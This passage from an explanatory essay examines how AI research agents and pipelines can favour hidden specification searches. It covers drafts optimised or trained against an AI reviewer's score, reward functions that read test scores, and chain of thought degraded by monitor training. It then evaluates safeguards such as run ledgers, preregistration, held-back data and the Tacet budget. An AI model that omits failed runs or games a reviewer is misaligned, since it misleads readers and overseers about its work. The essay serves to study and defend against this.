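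The other part concerns incentives. When reviewers can't observe quality and reward a visible sign instead, researchers put more effort into the sign and less into work that is harder to measure, such as better theory. Hullman doesn't think any reviewer can be made immune to this, and instead proposes that developers state what each sign is supposed to indicate, under what assumptions, how it should affect a decision, and how authors are likely to adapt.

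This argument is persuasive against rejecting papers for lacking a preregistration or reporting an unusual estimate, since many honest analyses have no plan and an unusual estimate may come from the best available measure. It has less force against checking for undisclosed selection. That check is closer to integrity filtering because it tests whether the research is what it claims to be, including whether the report accurately describes how the agent reached its result. An exploratory study with no plan and fragile results can pass if it discloses the analyses the agent tried.

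The strongest reply to Hullman is that a flag can lead to a request to disclose any other specifications, instead of deciding acceptance. In the example with a 17% false-alarm rate, 153 honest authors would then have to answer a question instead of having a paper rejected. If an agent did the analysis and kept its run record, answering might take minutes, and including the answer would improve the paper.

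Hullman argues that a similar fallback, in which AI points out presumed flaws and humans judge them, is insufficient because automated signals shape attention and incentives even under human oversight. An editor may well think less of a flagged paper before the author has replied. But a request to disclose the number of specifications leaves less to the editor's judgement than a verdict on quality does, because someone can check the number against the record. If there is no record, an author who hid a search can deny it.

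## When the agent is rewarded for passing AI review

An AI reviewer that scores reports can influence them before anyone submits them. An operator can use the reviewer to score an agent's drafts, then keep the highest-scoring draft and send the rest back for revision. If the reviewer gives lower scores to reports that disclose failed specifications, this process will favour reports that omit them, even if neither the agent nor the operator is trying to hide anything.

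### Three ways a score can favour omission

The simplest way to select for passing review is to generate many drafts and keep the one the reviewer scores highest. Suppose a pipeline produces ten reports on the job-training study. Five disclose all 20 specifications, and five leave out 19 of them to save space. The reviewer gives the disclosing reports an average of 6 out of 10 and the shorter ones an average of 7, with a standard deviation of one point in each group. If the scores are normally distributed, one of the shorter reports will get the highest score 86% of the time.

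The same step can select a post-hoc hypothesis. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Finance Scholarship* (2026) used language models to write several complete papers about the same pattern in stock returns, each with a different theory to explain it. It warns that this could industrialise HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). An operator who submitted the version with the highest score would let the reviewer choose the hypothesis.

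An agent that repeatedly revises one draft to raise its score can end up with the same omission. Suppose each round changes one passage and keeps the change only if the score improves. Deleting the paragraph on the 19 failed specifications raises the score, and the agent won't restore the paragraph later because that would lower the score. If each round has a 10% chance of trying that deletion, the paragraph has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of disappearing within 20 rounds.

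Training a model on the review score can make it routinely leave out failed specifications. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model write many reports and adjusts it so that high-scoring ones become more likely. Suppose the model at first leaves out failed specifications in 5% of its reports, and each round of training doubles the odds that it does so. After six rounds, it would leave them out in 77% of its reports, and it may do the same in later work that no reviewer scores.

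Training against a monitor can also make a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) less informative, and that reasoning is sometimes the only record of why an agent changed its analysis. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

All of these examples assume that disclosure lowers the score, and the evidence on that is mixed. If a reviewer marks down a paper for admitting that it reports only the best run, as in Nguyen and colleagues' planted error, deleting the admission raises the score. But one of Ebadian and colleagues' models rewarded a proposal for disclosing its flaw. A direct test would compare a report's scores with and without a list of failed specifications, but no such test appears to exist.

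There is also little evidence on how research agents respond to AI reviews. In the six-day machine-learning experiment, agents added caveats after criticism, which made their reports more open. But the agents in Gao and Xiao's pilot imitated top-rated reports, and if such reports omit failed specifications, agents that imitate them would do the same.

Luo and colleagues cite studies in which people manipulated the text of papers to get better scores from AI reviewers, but they did not test whether research agents do this. No published experiment appears to have revised or trained research agents to score better with an AI reviewer and then counted what their reports left out. The claim that revision and training would favour concealment is therefore inferred from how optimisation works in other tasks. Selection has been tested directly on research agents, although the score comes from inside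 the system.

### A search built into the pipeline

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit a method on the training set, compare methods on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen method works on new data. Luo and colleagues tested whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 follow this rule when choosing which experiment to continue with.

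Both systems make that decision with an internal reward function, a step that rates finished experiments. Agent Laboratory gives each experiment a score between 0 and 1 and builds on the highest-scoring one. The AI Scientist v2 looks at all the experiments together and picks one. In both systems, the reward function has access to the test scores.

The researchers collected 20 research projects for each system and took five candidates from each project's log. A candidate was a complete experiment with its plan, code and results. Candidate 1 had the best training, validation and test scores, and candidate 5 had the worst. They then made a second version of each set, reversing only the test scores so that candidate 1 had the worst and candidate 5 the best. The reward function chose ten times from each version of each set, which gave 200 choices per version for each system. A reward function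 that used only training and validation scores would have made the same choices in both versions.

| Candidate, ranked by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
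| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose candidate 5 in the original version, but chose it about half the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory still chose candidate 1 more often than any other, so test scores influenced its choices less.

Ten choices on the same project are not independent, but Luo and colleagues calculated their p-values as if they were, so the p-values are too small. But The AI Scientist v2 chose candidate 5 in 98 of 200 trials, and with ten trials per project, those choices must have come from at least ten of the 20 projects. Agent Laboratory's 20 choices of candidate 5 could have come from as few as two projects.

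The reversed scores are also unusual. Even a careful researcher might avoid a candidate with the best validation score and the worst test score, because it looks as if something went wrong. However, a researcher who followed the rule would not have seen the test scores at that stage. The experiment measured which candidate the system chose but did not measure how far its papers overstated their results.

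Choosing the candidate with the highest test score is a search through alternatives, and it inflates the reported score because every test score is partly luck. Suppose five candidates each have a true accuracy of 80%, and their luck is independent. With 100 test examples, their scores have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. The highest of the five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so the system would report about 84.7%. With 10,000 test examples, as in Luo and colleagues' dataset, the excess would be only about half a percentage point, but the excess grows as the system compares more candidates.

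The paper then describes one method and gives its real test score. The other four scores stay in the log, much like the 19 unreported specifications in the job-training example, except that here the search is built into the pipeline. A developer can prevent this by withholding the test scores from the reward function until it has made its selection.

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) had several independent agent runs search for better ways to combine economic forecasts. The runs beat the standard benchmarks in the evaluation that guided the search, but not all of them did so on data held back until afterwards.

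### When concealment pays

A simple model shows when a deliberate author would gain by hiding a search. It also applies to a pipeline that has no intentions, because selection and training favour whatever earns the most. Suppose that an accepted report is worth V = 100. A journal accepts 30% of the reports that disclose failed specifications, so honest disclosure is worth H = 30 on average. It accepts every report that conceals them unless its checker finds out, which happens with probability d = 0.1 and costs the author L = 200. Concealment pays when

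(1 − d)V − dL > H

which is the same as d < (V − H)/(V + L). With these numbers, concealment is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200, or 70, compared with 30 for honesty.

The journal can remove that advantage by raising the detection rate to 70/300, or 23.3%, or by leaving detection at 10% and accepting 70% of the reports that disclose failed specifications, which raises H to 70. In this example, raising H by three points reduces the advantage of concealment as much as raising detection by one percentage point. If disclosed null results were worth as much as positive ones (H = V), concealment would have a lower expected value than disclosure at any detection rate above zero.

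The value of disclosure matters even more inside an automatic pipeline, where the only penalty for failing review is usually losing the draft. With L = 0, the detection rate needed to make concealment unprofitable rises to 70%.

If the checker falsely flags honest reports at a rate f, and the journal punishes every flag, honesty is worth (1 − f)H − fL. If the checker can't distinguish the two kinds of report, d = f, and concealment is worth (1 − d)(V − H) more than honesty, whatever the penalty. Harsher punishment therefore does not deter hidden searches that leave no sign in the paper.

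Access to the run record can reverse the incentive to conceal. With only the paper, Luo and colleagues' auditor detects post-hoc selection with 32% recall and a 25% false-alarm rate. At those rates, concealment is worth 4 to an author and honesty is worth −28. With the code and logs, recall is 67% and the false-alarm rate is 27%, so concealment is worth −101 and honesty −32. Honesty is now better than concealment, but submitting nothing is better still. To make honest submission worthwhile, the journal would have to lower the penalty or have a person confirm each flag before punishing anyone.

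Rewarding disclosed null results also reduces false positives directly. *The Certainty Bound* (2026), a mathematical paper on scientific reliability, describes a researcher who tests up to m specifications one at a time and stops at the first significant result. After each null result, the researcher publishes it with probability q and otherwise tries the next specification. If there is no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that the search ends in a false positive is

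α(1 − sᵐ)/(1 − s), where s = (1 − α)(1 − q)

With α at 0.05 and 20 specifications, this is 64% if the researcher never publishes a null result, 21% if q is 20%, and 9.5% if q is 50%. The improvement comes entirely from ending the search sooner, so it doesn't require a checker.

Such a reward would create its own problems. A small, noisy sample will usually give a null result, so the reward should depend on whether the study could have detected an effect. An agent could also report failed runs that never happened to look open. This is an instance of Hullman's concern about rewarding visible signs of quality. A checker can guard against it only by comparing the disclosure with the run record.

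### Stricter filters on the same proposals

Developers might instead make the checker stricter. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether this leads to better results. In the preregistered experiment, a small language model proposed rules for scheduling factory jobs and for deciding how much computing work vehicles should pass to roadside units. The model had 100 sessions on each task and made 20 proposals per session.

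A verifier, which was an ordinary program, rejected proposed rules that failed its checks. The remaining rule with the best training score was then evaluated once on held-out data. Three versions of the verifier screened the same proposals. The weak one did minimal screening, the standard one enforced every constraint, and the strict one added a stress test. Chen and colleagues also ran the procedure on 20 random rules per session and measured how far the rule selected from the model's proposals beat the one selected from the random rules.

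This lead did not grow with each step up in verification, as it should have if stricter verification helped. In scheduling, it was 0.37 under the weak and standard verifiers and 0.47 under the strict one, a difference that could be chance (one-sided p = 0.11). In the vehicle task, which has its own scoring scale, it fell from 0.10 to 0.06 (p = 0.0013). More than half of this fall appears to have come from random rules doing better under the strict verifier, rather than from the model's rules doing worse.

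The standard verifier chose the same rule as the weak one in 199 of 200 sessions because the highest-scoring proposal almost always met the constraints. The stress test changed some choices, but not always for the better. In one vehicle session, it rejected a rule that would have scored 0.52 on the held-out data in favor of one that scored 0.

A filter also can't select a rule that nobody proposed. When Chen and colleagues merged the two sets of proposals, the winner was a random rule in nearly half of the sessions. Merging improved the held-out results in scheduling but not in the vehicle task. They did this analysis after seeing the main results and plan to test the idea in a preregistered follow-up.

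This experiment is weak evidence about AI review. The model had only half a billion parameters, and the verifiers screened decision rules, so there was no report in which to conceal anything. The strict verifier was also not very strict. On separate sets of test rules, it rejected 13 of 119 for the scheduling task and 112 of 310 for the vehicle task, where the weak verifier rejected 108. The model received feedback only from the standard verifier, so it had no chance to adapt to the strict one. The experiment is therefore relevant to choosing among existing drafts, but not to revision or training. Even when choosing among drafts, a stricter reviewer can't find an honest report if all ten omit the failed specifications.

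### When searching costs almost nothing

AI agents also make it easier to meet whatever standard a reviewer sets. Fishman and Sekeres (2026) modelled the consequences for journals, and Sekeres presents a simplified version in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*. In it, an editor requires a fixed number of favourable robustness checks, and the author can run many tests and submit only the favourable ones.

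Suppose the editor asks for three checks. Each check comes out favourable 5% of the time if the hypothesis is false and 50% of the time if it is true, and the checks are independent. Before seeing any results, the editor thinks the hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true.

| Tests the author can run | Chance of three favourable tests if false | Chance of three favourable tests if true | Chance the hypothesis is true, given three favourable tests |
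|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 12.5% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 7.5% | almost 100% | 77% |
| 50 | 46% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 100 | 88% | almost 100% | 22% |

The submitted checks look the same in every row. At 100 tests, they barely change the editor's original estimate of 20%. An AI reviewer that gives credit for a fixed number of robustness checks has the same problem.

*Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, by Fishman and Sekeres, estimates that AI agents make such testing about 170 times faster, according to a blog summary by dyb. The estimate compares a 14-minute automated reproduction with the fastest human reanalysis in a replication project, which took 40 hours. The median paper in their sample reported 50 regressions. To keep false discoveries at 5% of accepted findings at that speed, a journal would need about 7,000 favourable checks per paper.

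They offer that number to argue against counting checks, not to set a target. It depends on one timing comparison and on 103 economics papers, nearly all of them observational. The model's qualitative result is more useful. As dyb explains, a lower significance threshold leads authors to search harder without making the published evidence much more informative. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a model of peer review in which both authors and reviewers use AI, similarly finds that greater selectivity may intensify wasteful competition between authors without making reviews more informative.

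Authors gain a further advantage when they can run the reviewer's tool on their own drafts. Fourie's *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* models a screening tool that some authors game and others do not. The value of passing then depends on how hard it is to get past the tool, not on what the tool detects. The model assumes that authors can't game expert judgment, but an expert who sees only the paper can't see a hidden search either.

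Sekeres shows that an editor can recover the lost evidence by choosing the tests. If the editor draws three at random from a list of reasonable analyses, and all three are favourable, the hypothesis in the example has a 99.6% chance of being true, however many tests the author ran beforehand. This works only if the list predates the results, since an author who writes it afterwards could limit it to analyses that pass. The calculation also assumes independent tests, which Sekeres calls a failing because analyses of the same data usually overlap.

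Even an audit of every analysis on the list can't reveal a search across hypotheses. Suppose a false hypothesis has a 1% chance of passing the full audit. An agent that tries 100 independent false hypotheses has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, and it can submit that one with a complete and accurate set of checks.

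## Plans, run ledgers and tests fixed before the search

An agent that tests 100 hypotheses and submits the one that passed can write a paper with no visible fault. To catch it, a checker needs something that predates the result, such as a dated plan, a list of every run, or data the agent has never seen. If a paper studies only workers under 30, for example, the checker can look up whether the plan named that sample, or how many other samples the agent tried, instead of having to judge whether the choice was reasonable.

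### Plans for AI agents

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies in which AI agents are the subjects, for example as players in economic games. Researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for discarding unusable answers. They also name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting its result. Most of these fields would also suit studies in which an AI agent analyses the data.

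In the template, researchers also state how many prompts they tried during pilot work, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro doesn't treat fifteen discarded prompts as misconduct, but readers need to know about them because the registered prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected pattern.

A simulation in the same paper tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. Results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check.

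A vague plan gives little protection. "We will test whether the scheme raised wages, with suitable controls" fits all 20 specifications in the job-training example, so the agent could report any of them without departing from the plan.

The plan may also be registered after the search. Thomas and colleagues stress that preregistration works because the data don't exist when the researcher commits to a plan. An analyst agent usually receives a finished dataset, so it can run 20 specifications in a few minutes, register the best one and then run it again. The timestamp proves that the plan predates the paper, but not the search.

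One remedy is to give the agent the codebook and a file without the wage column, store its plan, and only then release the wages. But the user may have seen the wages already, or the model may know the dataset from its training.

### Comparing the plan with the paper

In research by humans, papers often depart from their plans. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies in which the median rate of discrepancies between registered and published primary outcomes was 31%. Many reviewers don't check trial registries. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had consulted one in the previous two years.

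Their tool, RegCheck, automates much of the reading. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. RegCheck splits both documents into short passages, finds the ones most relevant to each item, and gives them to a language model, which labels the item "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence". The user can click through to the quoted passages. By default, RegCheck makes a separate model call for each item so that a mistake on one doesn't affect the next.

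Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The registration names the average change in blood sugar as the primary outcome, but the paper reports the share of patients who fell below a threshold and doesn't mention the switch. The paper also excludes patients with a kidney-function score below 45 instead of 30, and includes 212 patients instead of 300 because recruitment was slow. RegCheck labels all three as deviations. A person still has to judge how much each matters, because the first could turn a null result into a positive one, while the third is disclosed and may be harmless.

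RegCheck's accuracy is unknown. Its developers say it seems generally very accurate in their own use, but that this does not replace the formal evaluation now under way. Experts disagree about what counts as a deviation, so the evaluation will test whether RegCheck agrees with people as often as they agree with one another. The developers also plan to test it on artificial documents with planted inconsistencies.

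*An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* measured accuracy on a narrower task, using language models to compare the outcomes registered on ClinicalTrials.gov with the results later posted there. Recall for any change of outcome was 97% and precision was 95%, at a cost of $0.13 to $1.80 per trial. Registry entries list outcomes in separate fields, so matching them is easier than matching a free-form plan with a paper. But even a somewhat less accurate comparison would be far more useful than auditing the paper alone, which caught 32% of post-hoc selection in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

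Such a comparison would also expose an agent that changed its verdict. In the immigration study, Claude Code often wrote a decision rule in its plan and then left it out of its conclusion. However, a match between plan and paper is weaker evidence than it seems if the agent registered ten plans and published the one that worked.

### A ledger the agent can't edit

A run ledger is a list of every analysis, written during the work by a system that the agent can't alter. Each entry might hold the time, the output, and a hash of the script and data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone edits the file. If each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, deleting one leaves the next with a hash that doesn't match the entry before it.

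The ledger gives a log audit a complete list of runs to compare with the report. If the ledger holds 20 wage regressions and the report includes one, the checker knows that 19 are unreported, even if the agent has deleted files from its folder.

CrossAudit, the auditing system that Dong studied, logs every call to a language model, with the cost and a fingerprint of the prompt. When work passes the audit, CrossAudit issues a receipt that ties the verdict to the exact version of the files, the auditor's rules and all its findings. Outsiders can verify the receipt without trusting the operator. But a log of language-model calls can't show how many analyses were run, because an agent can write a script in one call that fits 200 regressions. A ledger meant to expose a specification search has to record each statistical model the agent fits.

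A run ledger also has to cover every place where someone could analyse the data, including the user's own laptop. An institution can ensure this for confidential health or tax records by allowing access only through its own machines, but it can't do this for a public dataset.

### What tracing a number can prove

A ledger makes it easy to confirm that a reported number came from a real run, but not that the number is correct. In Dong's study of reported numbers, an ordinary program caught all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 that were consistently wrong.

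Every number in a report had a note naming its source file and quoting the relevant text, and the checking program compared the quotation with the file. To make the consistent errors, Dong multiplied a result by 1,000 or shifted it by 5%, then wrote the same wrong value in the log, the results file and the report. The program passed all of these errors because every quotation matched its source file.

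The AI auditor, which read each set of documents four times, flagged 23 of those 25. It gave a sound reason for 21, in one case calculating that a quantity reported as 1,000 should equal 1. The other two flags rested on wrong calculations. Its performance on the 49 inconsistent reports is not an independent test, because its prompt included the checking program's findings.

Rerunning the programs also exposed most of the faults, but it missed four in which the output was close to zero and the change was smaller than the comparison's tolerance.

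None of these methods would catch the job-training agent, because its estimate of 4.1% is genuine. Tracing a number shows where it came from, but not why the agent chose it over the others. The checker needs the plan or the rest of the ledger to find that out.

### Data held back until the analysis is fixed

An agent can also do all its searching on one part of the data and test the result on another. Suppose the job-training survey covers 2,000 workers. The owner of the data gives the agent the records of 1,000 workers, picked at random, and keeps the rest. The agent tries any number of specifications and submits one script, which the owner runs once on the other 1,000 records.

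If the scheme has no effect and the test is sound, the script's run on the held-back data is significant 5% of the time, whether the agent tried one specification or 500, because the search could not respond to rows that nobody had seen. The checker only has to confirm that the script predates the release of those data and that the paper reports the result of that run. Holding back data also protects against searches that leave no trace in a log, such as a glance at a plot or a user's earlier sessions.

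The held-back rows provide this protection only once. If twenty agents submit scripts and the operator reports the best result on those rows, the false-positive rate can rise to 64% again. The two parts of the data must also be independent. If members of the same household appear in both, some of the chance patterns the agent found in one part will recur in the other.

Holding data back doesn't work for a public dataset that the user can download. Vaccaro adds that experiments on AI agents often have no test set to hold out, because the experiment is itself the evaluation.

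### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a four-step protocol, which they call preregistering for the next LLM, as a substitute for held-back data when a language model is the measuring instrument. In their example, a researcher has a model judge calorie intake from food diaries. The researcher can change the prompt and measure again at once, so an ordinary plan proves little.

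1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Preregister them, with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on the first such model.

The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new model qualifies. It might name the model families and set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a limit on invalid answers.

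The researchers tested this on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by people, as human or AI-generated. A configuration of prompt and settings counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated. In the other, models judged, for each of 100 food diaries, which of two consecutive days had fewer calories, and a hack succeeded if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies and checked whether each successful hack also worked on the next model.

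A configuration that had hacked one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). The researchers also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, six failed on Grok. With so few cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 97%.

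The protocol also held up fairly well against a researcher who tried to beat it. When the researcher registered the configuration that looked most promising on current or past models, the hack failed at least 60% of the time. When only one company's models were eligible, it failed at least 50% of the time, though some of these groups were small. Real effects in the diary task survived a change of model about as often as a second measurement with the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

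The diary result is weaker than it looks because the threshold for a hack was low. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs has a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times. Only 2 of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the rate the researchers give as significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Many of the others may have been noise, which would often disappear in a new measurement.

A comparison with all the valid results is more informative. In the diary task, 24% of all combinations of model and configuration crossed the threshold. Configurations that had hacked one model crossed it again 27% of the time on the next model, so searching on the old model gained the researcher almost nothing. In the review task, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some hacks carried over.

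A researcher could also register several configurations in secret. If each has an independent 27% chance of working on the next model, the chance that at least one of five will work is about 80%. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and that OSF, another registry, makes plans public after an embargo. Waiting for a newer model is not enough without a plan, since at least one configuration could still hack four of the six models released after Thomas and colleagues' registration.

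The experiment varied only the prompts and settings. If the researcher had also chosen which diaries to include based on the results, the next model would probably judge most of them the same way, so the biased sample could still produce the desired result. The protocol doesn't help with an ordinary wage survey either, because the recorded wages stay the same whichever model runs the analysis.

### A budget for statistical claims

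Another approach is to let the agent run any number of tests but count each one against a budget. Abuah (2026), in *TACET*, describes Tacet, a Python library that gives each analysis such a budget. Describing the data uses none of it. To claim that one group does better than another, the analyst has to stake part of the budget, and the claim is supported only if its p-value is no larger than the stake. Tacet deducts the stake whether or not the claim is supported, and adds a refund to the budget for each supported claim.

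The table shows two claims about a leaderboard of AI programming systems, made in both possible orders. The opening budget is 0.025, the stake on each claim is half the remaining budget, and the refund is 0.025.

| Order | Claim | Budget before | Stake | p | Outcome | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | Rank 1 beats rank 20 | 0.0250 | 0.01250 | 0.00195 | Supported | 0.03750 |
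| A, second | Rank 2 beats rank 11 | 0.0375 | 0.01875 | 0.01367 | Supported | 0.04375 |
| B, first | Rank 2 beats rank 11 | 0.0250 | 0.01250 | 0.01367 | Refused | 0.01250 |
| B, second | Rank 1 beats rank 20 | 0.0125 | 0.00625 | 0.00195 | Supported | 0.03125 |

The evidence is the same in both orders, but order B supports only one claim because its first claim failed and used up half the budget. If the job-training agent had to make a claim for each run in its log, its first three claims would fail (p = 0.71, 0.48 and 0.09). The next stake would be about 0.0016, so a p-value of 0.03 would be far too large to pass.

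This rule, a form of alpha-investing, limits the ratio of the expected number of false claims to the expected number of supported claims plus a constant. The analyst doesn't have to say in advance how many tests there will be, but can declare the largest p-value expected for each claim. Tacet then works out, before reading any data, whether the budget would cover all the claims.

Tacet also records how the code selected a sample. An analyst can select patients over 65 from enrolment records, but can select patients who responded to treatment only after reading the outcomes. Tacet permanently marks samples selected using outcomes and never gives them the more lenient terms available for planned or one-sided claims. This rule doesn't depend on the analyst's intent, which makes it well suited to AI agents.

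A checker can read the list of claims and charges, but an agent could still get around the accounting. It could print average wages by age, notice a gap among younger workers, then write a new program that selects everyone under 30. That program uses only age to select the sample, so the selection would count as clean.

An agent can also search over the order in which claims are tested. The leaderboard has 134 entries, which give 8,911 pairwise claims. When Abuah ordered them by a rule that ignored the results, such as submission date, Tacet supported none of them, but it supported several hundred under some random orders. An agent that first ran the tests elsewhere could pick a favourable order, or restart with a fresh budget. Someone other than the agent therefore needs to keep a ledger of Tacet runs.

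### Thresholds that assume a search

If no trustworthy record exists, a journal can set a stricter significance threshold for everyone. In *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking*, McCloskey and Michaillat (2024) model how researchers search for significance and respond to a stricter threshold, then calculate how strict it must be to keep spurious findings at the intended rate. Calibrated to medical science, the model gives a threshold one fifth of the usual significance level. A test at the 5% level then requires p below 0.01, which raises the critical value of a two-sided z-test from 1.96 to 2.58.

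The checker only has to compare the reported p-value with 0.01, and the job-training result fails. But a threshold calibrated on medical research may be too lenient for agents, which can search with much less effort than human researchers. At a threshold of 0.01, the chance of at least one false positive is 4.9% for five independent tests, 18% for twenty and 60% for ninety. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated trials, the median number of tests self-reported by GPT-6-Luna was ninety.

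The threshold also treats honest and dishonest analysts alike. Gunsilius and colleagues' replays on the minimum-wage and immigration data started from five reported p-values between 0.012 and 0.041. All five would fail the threshold, including the one from Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose choice of analysis showed no sign of selection.

### What the safeguards cost

The next table compares the benefit and drawback of these measures in a simple case. The middle column gives the chance of a false positive when an agent runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist. The last column gives the chance that an honest analyst's only test detects a real effect that an ordinary test on the full data would detect 80% of the time.

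| Safeguard | False positive after 20 tests | Real effect detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 80% |
| One test named in a genuine plan | 5% | 80% |
| Half of the data held back | 5% | 51% |
| Tacet, with the budget above | 2.5% | 62% |
| p below 0.01 | 18% | 59% |

A genuine plan is the best option in this case because it doesn't reduce statistical power. But the analyst has to know which test to run before seeing the data, and the checker has to trust that the plan came first. Holding back data requires less foresight and less trust, but it makes an honest analyst much more likely to miss a real effect. The figure for Tacet assumes that the agent runs every test through it.

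Plans can also discourage exploration if reviewers treat every departure as a fault. In the immigration study, every run of Claude Code fitted more models than it had planned, so a strict comparison would have flagged every run. Vaccaro's template avoids this by having researchers label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory. The checker can then compare the confirmatory claims with the plan and require only that the report describe the rest as exploratory. Research with no plan can also pass if it is reported as exploratory, which answers part of Hullman's objection to using preregistration as a filter.

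These records help only if someone asks for them. The United States and Europe legally require clinical trials to be registered. Cummins and colleagues report that the next version of INSPECT-SR, a checklist for judging whether trials are trustworthy, will endorse RegCheck. Vaccaro calls on conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard for experiments with AI agents. Thomas and colleagues suggest that venues encourage their protocol for any study that relies on a language model's labels, as many already do for sharing code and data.

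Encouragement works less well for ledgers. If a journal makes them optional, an author whose ledger shows 19 unreported regressions can leave it out, and the checker can't tell that author from one who never kept a ledger. A requirement would remove that option, but authors would need a ledger system in place before they start the analysis, because nobody can reconstruct a trustworthy ledger afterwards.
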